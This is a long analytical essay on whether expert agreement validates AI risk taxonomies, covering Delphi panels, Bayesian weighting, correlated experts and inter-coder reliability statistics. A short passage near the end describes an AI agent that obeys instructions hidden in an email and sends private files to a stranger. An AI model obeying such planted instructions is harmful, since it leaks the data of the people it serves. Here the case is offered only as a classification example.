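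Conformity can make an estimate better or worse. Suppose three panellists estimate a quantity at 100 and two at 300, so the average is 180. If the two outliers then move to 180, the average falls to 132. Although nobody has learned anything, the panel is now more accurate if the true answer is 100 and less accurate if it is 300. Dalkey often found an improvement, because the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. With a new AI risk, however, the outliers may be the only panellists who have studied it, so their moving towards the average could make the estimate worse.

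Dropout can create consensus even if nobody changes a rating. Suppose 100 people rate a risk, and 60 choose 5, 25 choose 4 and 15 choose 2. Only 85% are within one point of the median, so there is no consensus. If ten of the 15 dissenters then leave, 94% of the remaining ratings are within one point of the median and 67% equal it, which satisfies the strictest version of the rule in the 2026 study. In that study, 58 people did not complete all three rounds. This may not have affected the results, but comparing their first ratings with everyone else's would help readers judge whether it did.

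Researchers can separate these explanations with a few additions to an ordinary panel:

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Learning | Give some panellists only the reasons, with no ratings, and check whether they change their answers. Include some questions with known answers and see whether ratings move towards the truth. |
| Conformity | Show randomly chosen panellists a median that is one point too high, and tell them afterwards. |
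| Dropout | Compare the first ratings of those who left and those who stayed. Recalculate the change using only people who completed every round. |
| Second thoughts | Ask some panellists to rate the risks again with no feedback at all. |

The most direct test is to show some panellists a false median. Suppose the true median for a risk is 3, half the panel sees this figure and the other half sees 4, and everyone reads the same comments. If the next round's average rating is 3.1 in the first half and 3.7 in the second, the difference of 0.6 must come from the figure they saw, because nothing else differed between them. It can be reasonable for panellists to move towards the view of well-informed colleagues, but their new ratings would mostly repeat the group's opinion and add little evidence of their own.

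Researchers can avoid deceiving panellists by using Dalkey's proposal to tell each one only how their answer ranked within the group. This gives panellists a reason to think again but no figure to copy. Researchers can also look for people who move past the median. Dalkey pointed out that if everyone only moved towards the median, it would stay where it was, so a change in it requires some people to cross over. Those people are unlikely to be just following the group, and their comments may show which arguments changed their minds.

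## How much agreement among experts adds to the evidence

A panel's endorsement of a taxonomy is evidence that it is complete only if experts would be less likely to endorse an incomplete one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each endorsement should change the probability that the taxonomy is complete.

### What an endorsement is worth

The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

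new odds = old odds × (endorsement rate for complete taxonomies / endorsement rate for incomplete ones)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator gives a taxonomy a 0.30 chance of being complete. Experts endorse 90% of complete taxonomies and 80% of incomplete ones, because gaps are hard to notice. The odds that the taxonomy is complete start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. One endorsement multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability to about 0.33.

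Ten independent endorsements each multiply the odds by 1.125, and together they raise the probability that the taxonomy is complete to about 0.58. The endorsements are independent if, once the regulator knows whether the taxonomy is complete, one expert's answer doesn't help predict another's. If all ten experts are repeating the verdict of one influential review, their endorsements together add little more evidence than a single one.

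| Evidence | Probability that the taxonomy is complete |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One endorsement | 0.33 |
| Ten endorsements that repeat one source | Little more than 0.33 |
| Ten independent endorsements | 0.58 |
| One endorsement from a stricter expert, who endorses only 30% of incomplete taxonomies | 0.56 |
| One refusal to endorse, from an ordinary expert | 0.18 |

One strict reviewer therefore provides almost as much evidence as ten lenient ones. Refusals also matter more than endorsements when most experts endorse most things. In this example, about six endorsements cancel one refusal, so a study that reports only how many people approved may leave out its best evidence. Strigini makes a similar point about systems that must almost never fail. An expert who predicts that such a system will fall short is easier to believe than one who predicts success, because the first has probably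 seen similar projects fail.

Researchers could measure both endorsement rates by running the experiment with removed categories. If the rates were 75% for the full list and 70% for the shortened one, as in the invented example, ten independent endorsements would raise the regulator's probability from 0.30 to only 0.46.

### Why a majority can be wrong

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem assumes a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It also assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with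 the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of a group of 101 about 98%.

Reviewers of taxonomies may not meet the competence assumption. The regulator's experts correctly judge 90% of complete taxonomies but only 20% of incomplete ones. Since the regulator thinks the taxonomy is more likely to be incomplete, each expert has only a 41% chance of being right. The majority of a larger panel would be even less likely to be right, because 11 independent experts would endorse an incomplete taxonomy by majority about 99% of the time. The exact share of endorsements would still be informative, because about 80% of a large panel would endorse an incomplete taxonomy, compared with about 90% for a complete one. Reporting only that "most experts agreed" omits that information.

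The independence assumption is just as doubtful. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more realistic version of the theorem that accounts for such common causes. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the chance that the shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the literature on AI risk misled readers about a taxonomy's completeness in 40% of cases and guided them correctly in the rest, even a very large panel of those readers would be right only 60% of the time.

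### The effective number of experts

For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much dependence costs. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the result for n experts who are all equally correlated:

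effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, or the average correlation if the pairs differ. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. As the number of experts, n, grows, the effective number of independent experts levels off near 1/ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 experts are worth | 272 experts are worth | Upper limit |
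|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 73 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts were only 0.1, the 272 experts in the largest Delphi study of AI risks would provide about as much evidence as 10 independent experts. The 34 who rated environmental harm would provide about as much as 8, so the extra raters on more widely rated risks would have added little. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 provide more evidence than 272 with a correlation of 0.3, which suggests that organisers should put less effort into enlarging a panel and more into finding people who have learned about AI from different sources.

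The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Broomell and Budescu report much higher correlations: an average of 0.60 among 13 staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. None of their examples concerns AI risk. The correlation between AI experts' errors would be hard to measure, because nobody can calculate an error until the outcome is known. The *Time* figure is a correlation between forecasts, not errors, and good forecasts correlate partly because they all track the actual outcomes. Putting 0.60 into the formula could therefore understate how useful the *Time* panel was.

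In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts' answers correlate less when the experts use different information, but also when the answers contain more random error. A low correlation is therefore not always a good sign. Discussion among experts gives each of them more information but also makes their information more alike.

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, such as the panel's probabilities of catastrophe. It does not apply directly to yes-or-no endorsements, and it can't be used to predict whether someone will suggest a missing category.

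### When consensus indicates knowledge

Readers of a validation study rarely know the correlation between its experts, but they can often find out who the experts were and what evidence they used. Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that people may infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. A group might instead agree because of luck, a shared source of error, or a wish to appear united. In 1956, for example, American geneticists published a joint report on radiation that hid their disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and that the public could not cope with uncertainty.

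Miller proposes three conditions that make such explanations less likely: shared standards, varied evidence and social diversity. Each is a matter of degree.

Experts share standards only if they mean the same things by their key terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. AI risk experts meet this condition only in part. Panellists in the 2026 Delphi study, for example, understood the AI welfare category in different ways. Similarly, two reviewers who agree that a taxonomy is "complete" may be endorsing different claims, since one may mean that it includes every risk in the literature and the other that it includes every risk they meet at work.

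Evidence is varied when several methods appear to support the same conclusion and nobody has ignored or suppressed contrary findings. Some individual AI risks meet this condition fairly well. For example, practitioners' votes and Microsoft's attacks on its own agents both support ranking prompt injection highly, although the public incident record does not. The evidence that a whole taxonomy is complete is usually much narrower. It often consists of earlier taxonomies, many of which derive from the same sources, and the opinions of people who have read them.

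Miller explains the need for social diversity with a thought experiment. Suppose epidemiologists and chemists all found passive smoking harmless, and it then emerged that tobacco companies had funded every study. The evidence would be varied, but few people would still trust it. An equivalent check on AI risk would include people with no financial ties to AI companies, people from countries that import the technology, and people whom AI systems have harmed. But most of the 2026 panel came from Europe or North America.

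Recruiting experts from several professions may not make their views independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes a large panel that makes regular forecasts about AI, found no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. This agreement is much stronger evidence if the four groups reached their views separately than if they follow the same news and read the same reports.

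Some philosophers think agreement can be stronger evidence when the group is large and varied. Aviezer Tucker argues that if a large group agrees without coercion, and no subgroup shares an interest or bias that would explain its agreement, knowledge is the best explanation. Miller replies that different biases can lead to the same mistake. For about thirty years, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the main cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies had reason to prefer a chronic illness to one that antibiotics could cure. A familiar AI taxonomy could likewise win support from academics because their colleagues cite it, from companies because their controls already follow it, and from regulators because it resembles existing law.

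Jacob Stegenga makes the opposite criticism, according to Miller's review *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. He holds that social diversity is unnecessary in principle if a group considers all the available evidence, judges it by several criteria, and uses methods strict enough to limit personal interpretation. Too much diversity might even weaken that limit. This view is reasonable for deciding whether a drug works, where the group has trials to assess. Diversity seems more important for judging whether a list of risks is complete, because strict methods cannot make up for evidence that nobody in the group thought to collect.

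### Experts' track records

Experts' track records offer a more direct check on their judgment, at least on questions with known answers. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock first became interested in expert forecasts because highly respected analysts in the 1980s disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts for about two decades and found that simple rules, such as extending recent trends, did better on average than the experts.

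Early forecasts about AI were no more impressive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. The researchers could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence. It brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. These included four measures of AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group gave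 to the actual outcome.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median forecast was also considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. These results support consulting experts and combining their answers, but combining answers only cancels errors that go in different directions. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, so any average of their forecasts would have been an underestimate too. Even the combined forecasts were no more accurate than a program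 that simply extended current trends.

More recent forecasts have often erred in the same direction. Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, which suggests that people shouldn't be dismissed just because they have a financial interest.

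Forecasts of risk are more relevant to taxonomies than forecasts of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. For example, they predicted a top score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. The forecasters did worse on real-world consequences. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure.

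One question in that survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. The company removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the question never had an answer and even the best forecaster could not have scored well on it.

Researchers can give more weight to experts who are more accurate. Roger Cooke's method for doing this starts with test questions whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert might give a best estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. On 20 questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the truth. If only 10 do, a statistical test will show that a well-calibrated expert would almost never do so badly, and the method will give this expert almost no weight. Experts also gain weight by giving narrower ranges, so they can't do well just by making their ranges wide.

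Giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions works only if their skill carries over to the question of interest. In the tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gives little guidance on whose estimates of catastrophe to believe. A more relevant test for reviewers of a taxonomy would be whether they notice that categories have been removed, and researchers could give more weight to those who are good at this.

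### When there is no better evidence

Some AI risks have no track record because the harm has never happened. A regulator who must decide this year whether to require tests for such a harm can't wait for incidents, and expert judgment may be the best evidence available. Strigini describes the same problem in safety engineering, where some systems must be more reliable than ordinary testing can prove. Experts on AI risk also know things that laypeople don't, and ignoring their agreement would be foolish.

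This is a good argument for consulting experts, but the best available evidence can still be weak. In the regulator's example, one endorsement moves the probability from 0.30 to 0.33 whether or not better evidence exists. The argument is most convincing when experts explain how a particular harm could arise. If an expert describes how two pricing agents could learn to keep prices high, other people can check each step or try it in a simulation, and the category belongs in the taxonomy even if only one expert proposed it. A claim that a list has no gaps can't be checked this way.

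### Is familiarity a kind of usefulness?

A taxonomy can be useful because other people already know it. Suppose 20 organisations each classify incidents in their own way. Comparing every pair would take 190 mappings, but if they all used the same taxonomy, they would need none. New staff would also need less training, and a regulator could add up reports from different companies. An expert who would use a taxonomy because everyone else does therefore has a good reason to adopt it, but that reason is poor evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

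Correlation between experts' opinions doesn't reduce the benefit of many people using the same taxonomy. If 272 people adopt a taxonomy because they all read the same report, their agreement may be no stronger as evidence than a few independent opinions, but the taxonomy still has 272 users. Endorsements are therefore better evidence that a taxonomy is useful in this way than that it is complete, provided that the people who say they will use it do so.

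Many other taxonomies could provide the same benefit if enough people used them, just as drivers can keep to either side of the road if they all choose the same one. Familiarity is a sensible reason to choose between taxonomies of similar quality, but it does not show that the familiar one helps anyone find a risk. A shared taxonomy may even make risks harder to find, because every organisation that uses it may overlook the risks it omits. Organisations could avoid some of this problem by reporting incidents under the common taxonomy but using other lists, or none, when they look for new risks.

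The benefit also depends on people using the categories in the same way. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, governments agreed on a population policy while leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Saul Halfon, whom Miller cites, calls this a "functional consensus", in which people can act as if they agree. That may be enough to get a policy adopted, but not to count incidents. Two companies could each report ten "privacy" incidents and mean quite different events, and the difference might go unnoticed because the word is familiar.

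## Agreement between coders who apply the same taxonomy

Researchers test a taxonomy's reliability, meaning whether people apply it consistently, by giving several people the same cases and comparing the labels they choose. A taxonomy can fail this test even if every expert has called its definitions clear.

### How a coding study works

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They followed the usual steps:

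1. **Write a codebook.** This document defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases.
2. **Train the coders.** They practise on some of the incidents, and the team revises any definitions that cause confusion.
3. **Code independently.** Two people label each incident without seeing each other's answers.
4. **Compare the labels.** Jiao and colleagues calculated agreement for a random sample of 150 incidents.
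5. **Resolve the disagreements.** The coders discuss the incidents they labelled differently and settle on a final label.

Step 4 has to come before step 5, because coders agree on everything once they have settled all their differences. Agreement on the practice cases is also weak evidence, since the team may have rewritten the definitions to suit those cases.

A codebook's rules can settle cases on which reasonable people would otherwise disagree. In one incident, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The team coded harm by its reported outcome, so they counted this as physical harm, though it could also be considered psychological. In another, a school's weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and police handcuffed the student. Nobody was injured, so the team coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms. Such rules help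 coders agree, but other rules could have worked just as well.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that both coders put in the same category. However, coders who paid no attention to the cases would still agree sometimes, and they would agree often if both used one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

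Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the coders assigned labels at random, with each coder using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two coders classify 100 incidents as either misuse or system failure:

| | Coder B: misuse | Coder B: system failure |
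|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: misuse** | 90 | 5 |
| **Coder A: system failure** | 5 | 0 |

The two coders agree on 90% of the 100 incidents. But each coder chose "misuse" 95 times, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), which is about −0.05.

Some statisticians call this result a paradox, because coders who agree nine times out of ten score lower than coders tossing coins would be expected to. They object that coders do not assign labels at random, and that most of the 90 incidents may have been obvious cases of misuse. An alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates, and gives these coders 0.89. Kappa's defenders reply that the coders never agreed on a system failure, so there is no evidence that they could tell failures from misuse.

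The defenders seem right when a study asks only what share of incidents were misuse. Both coders would report 95%, so their disagreements don't affect the total. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) relies on this argument. It used language models to label failures in chatbot conversations, and it prioritizes raw agreement because it aims to describe broad patterns rather than individual conversations. But an investigator looking for every system failure would need the coders to agree on individual cases.

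Reporting agreement separately for each category avoids much of the dispute. Of the 190 times a coder chose "misuse", the other agreed 180 times (95%). A coder chose "system failure" ten times, and the other never agreed. Ten disputed cases are too few to show what confused the coders, so researchers could look for more incidents that might be system failures.

The problem is common in real studies. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two people agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a bug report contained a summary, but kappa was close to zero because nearly all the reports contained one. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which labels the failures of AI agents that diagnose faults in software, reports 97.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.53. Its reviewers only accepted or rejected labels that someone else had assigned. They may have accepted labels they would not have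 chosen themselves, as the security experts at JPMorgan may have done with the STRIDE threat types.

#### Other measures and their thresholds

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits categories with no natural order, but if coders rate severity from 1 to 4, a 2 against a 3 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Weighted kappa allows for this:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

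The common quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, with missing labels, and with ordered or unordered categories. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) needed this flexibility because its 16 volunteers rated reports in changing pairs. Alpha was 0.75 for reports released with a model and 0.83 for later reports, and 96% of paired ratings were within one point of each other.

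Thresholds for "good" agreement rest mostly on convention. On one popular scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Krippendorff recommends drawing firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones from 0.67. In the study of children, alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for the failures behind them, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional. Their coders had the most trouble separating improper use from malicious use, and breaches of social norms from breaches of governance rules.

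### A pilot with ten incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database, because the team expects more incidents than people can read. Mylius (2025) introduced the tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* and estimated from spot checks that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two humans' ratings would differ.

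The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents using five taxonomies:

- the severity of ten types of harm;
- the risk level under the European Union's AI Act;
- the repository's Causal Taxonomy;
- its seven domains;
- its 24 subdomains.

The reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. The team attributes the disagreements to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete incident reports, and taxonomies that require judgment. Few incidents cause all ten types of harm, so many severity ratings were probably very low, which can reduce kappa even when reviewers usually agree.

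The reviewers then discussed their answers and agreed on a label for every rating, and the team compared eight language models' ratings with these labels. Several models reached the human baseline on harm severity, the domains and the Causal Taxonomy before any changes to the instructions. The models did much worse on the AI Act, where four of the eight had a negative kappa. The team asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the explanations for the mistaken ratings and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

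The team had used the same ten incidents to find the mistakes, write the clarifications and choose the best version, so some improvement was likely even if the clarifications don't help with new incidents. If six sets of instructions each produced the right label 60% of the time in the long run, and their results varied independently, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one got eight or more of the ten incidents right. The team plans to set aside other incidents for future checks, which is the right remedy.

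The human baseline was also easier to reach than it sounds, because it measured how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, while the models' scores measured agreement with the consensus. If the reviewers had agreed on six of ten incidents and settled two of the other four in each reviewer's favor, each would have matched the consensus on eight. A model that matched it on six would have "met the human baseline" while doing worse than either reviewer.

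Ten incidents are too few to estimate agreement precisely for any pair of reviewers. If two reviewers agree on seven out of ten, their long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The severity scores use 100 ratings, but the ten ratings of each incident depend on the same reports, so they provide less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. The MIT AI Risk Repository team acknowledges this and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. A pilot of this size is useful for finding confusing instructions, and this one did find some, but it doesn't establish that models classify incidents as well as experts.

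Perfect agreement on a small sample still leaves considerable doubt about how consistently coders would agree on a larger one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) presents a taxonomy of failures in AI evaluation. Its author and one other engineer agreed on all 20 incidents they both labelled, which the paper calls strong evidence that experts can apply the categories consistently. But two people who agree on 86% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about 5% of the time. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) shows the uncertainty more clearly by reporting a kappa of 0.89 for 31 incidents, with a plausible range from 0.75 to 1.00.

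### Agreement among the people who wrote the definitions

MAST is a taxonomy of the ways that systems of several AI agents fail at their tasks. Its 14 failure modes include repeating a step and ignoring another agent's input. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST from more than 150 traces, which are complete records of a system's attempt at a task. The traces average over 15,000 lines each. Three of the project's six expert annotators took part in the agreement study.

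| Round | Traces | Kappa | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.24 | The annotators added, split, merged and redefined failure modes until they agreed |
| 2 | 5 new ones | 0.92 | They kept the taxonomy as it was |
| 3 | 5 new ones | 0.84 | The team tested a language model against this round's labels, then had it label the rest of the collection |

The paper's headline kappa of 0.88 is the average of rounds 2 and 3, which used new traces specifically to avoid testing the taxonomy on the cases used to revise it. Many studies don't take this precaution. The rise from 0.24 also shows how vague initial definitions can be, even to the people who just wrote them.

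But the same three annotators had spent the first round arguing about what each failure mode meant, and they may have reached understandings that the written definitions leave out. Outsiders working only from the document might agree considerably less often. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in another field. Three experienced annotators all agreed on whether a text was stigmatising 62% of the time. When a newcomer joined two of them for the next round, the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the texts, and the other two in 30% and 25%.

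The test also used only ten traces across rounds 2 and 3. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which has its own taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, used 536 cases. Three people each labelled every case before any discussion, and their kappa was 0.57. All three chose the same set of categories for only 52% of the cases. Agreement was lowest for the category of repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.37, and the team wrote an explicit rule for it. The two taxonomies differ too much for these figures to show that MAST is better or worse. But agreement on this kind of labelling may usually be closer to the 0.57 found on hundreds of cases than to the 0.88 found on ten.

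Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as their language-model annotator. When its instructions included examples, it agreed with the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so it could reach high percentage agreement by marking most of them absent. It found 77% of the failures the humans had found, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm. Without the examples, kappa was 0.58.

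The team later extended the work to seven systems and more than 200 tasks, and others have adopted MAST. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used it to label failed runs and reported 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure in each run. Developers have also used it to try to improve their systems, which provides a different kind of evidence from coder agreement.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) labels incidents in the AI Incident Database by the harm they caused. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET labels by 2024. Two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review the results, and CSET checks a random selection before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

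This procedure is stricter than the MIT repository's, in which a single coder assigned most of the labels. However, the database's description of it includes no kappa or percentage agreement. Double annotation and review can remove mistakes from the final labels, but readers also need to know how often the two annotators initially disagreed. The original pairs of labels would be enough to calculate this, if CSET kept them.

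*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes where annotators disagreed. Its taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

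CSET spent a year labelling about 100 incidents and refining its definitions. For tangible harm, the taxonomy records whether the harm happened, nearly happened or could happen in future. For intangible harm, CSET dropped the distinction between actual and potential harm because it was too unclear and news reports contained too little detail. CSET also recorded only three kinds of intangible harm, partly because annotators could assess them with reasonable certainty. It left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions.

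These decisions made sense for a team that wanted dependable data, but they show that a taxonomy can become more reliable by recording less. Merging two categories can never lower percentage agreement, and removing a difficult category often raises it. When agreement improves between two editions, readers should therefore check whether the later one still makes the same distinctions.

Harm is sometimes, but not always, the easiest part of an incident to code. In *ATBench* (2026), three people labelled 50 unsafe runs of AI agents. On average they matched the final label 85% of the time for the harm but only 67% for how the agent had failed. The study of children found a smaller difference in the same direction. In a trial of an AI security taxonomy, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three authors disagreed most about harm, but two of them knew much less about the subject than the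 third. Training might have helped those two, but it would do little for annotators who disagree about whether embarrassment is a harm.

Sometimes an incident has no clear boundaries. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities began using the algorithm, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. Editors must also decide whether this is one incident or thousands. Two coders may disagree about such a case even if every category is perfectly defined.

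### One flaw, several points of view

Security researchers had the same difficulty long before people began classifying AI incidents. Bishop and Bailey argued in 1996 that the vulnerability taxonomies of the time could not assign each flaw to a single class, because the class depended on the point of view. For example, a program might check whether a user may write to a file and then open it, which lets an attacker swap the file between the two steps. The flaw can be described as a change after the check, from the program's point of view, or as a failure to make checking and opening a single step, from the operating system's.

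Attacks on AI agents can be just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email and sends private files to a stranger. Someone studying the model would call this prompt injection. The company that deployed the agent might call it excessive agency, because the agent was able to send files without asking. The owner of the files would call it sensitive information disclosure. All three labels fit, and they are the top three entries in OWASP's 2026 list.

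*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly argues that the available categories for incidents overlap and serve different purposes, so reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Low agreement may then mean that coders took different points of view rather than that they misread the definitions. A codebook can allow several labels for each case or specify the point of view, for example by telling coders to choose the weakness that the developer could have fixed.

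#### Severity scores for vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is widely used but can be applied inconsistently. Analysts answer eight questions about a vulnerability, such as whether an attack requires a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. Companies use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to each score four common vulnerabilities or security weaknesses.

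The users were split almost evenly on some questions. One vulnerability let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, where it would run when someone visited. 58% said an attack required action by a user, which is the correct answer under the official guidance because the victim has to visit the page. On "scope", whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other for every vulnerability tested. The agreement coefficients for scope were all below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

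Many users also disagreed with their own earlier scores. When 59 of them rescored two of the same items nine months later, 68% gave at least one a different severity level. Depending on the item, 34% to 56% of users changed their rating.

Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how many answers were correct. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but 30% of participants had never read them. Coders can also agree on a wrong answer. When Wunder and colleagues asked what the "availability" question covered, 57% chose an answer that included access to data, which the documentation excludes.

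In the survey, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, yet about 80% still called it useful. These views may be compatible, since several participants valued having a common way to explain severity to customers. But experts' agreement that a system is useful is weak evidence that it is reliable. A study that asked these participants only whether CVSS was useful would have reported a favorable result and missed their doubts about its consistency.

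### Language models as coders

Researchers increasingly use language models to do the coding, because a model can label thousands of incidents in an afternoon. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models from different families coded 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, along with 30 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The coding covered 20 characteristics that might affect the risks of AI agents, such as long tasks or memory that several agents share. The team then chose six of these characteristics, partly by how often they appeared. The team acknowledges some circularity, because another criterion was whether its own framework had a result for the characteristic.

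Models from different families are a sensible choice, since two copies of one model would tend to repeat each other's mistakes. But Zhao and colleagues give no agreement figure in describing their method, and even good agreement would have been hard to interpret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially when they share a developer or underlying architecture, or when they are individually more accurate. Better models may therefore be less independent as checks on one another.

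*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also found that different models misclassified the same documents far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Shared errors can make two models look more reliable than they are. In an invented example, two models each mislabel 20 of 100 incidents in a scheme with two categories. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about four incidents and both right about 64, so they will agree on 68%. If they share 15 of their errors, they will agree on 90%, although each model still labels only 80% of the incidents correctly.

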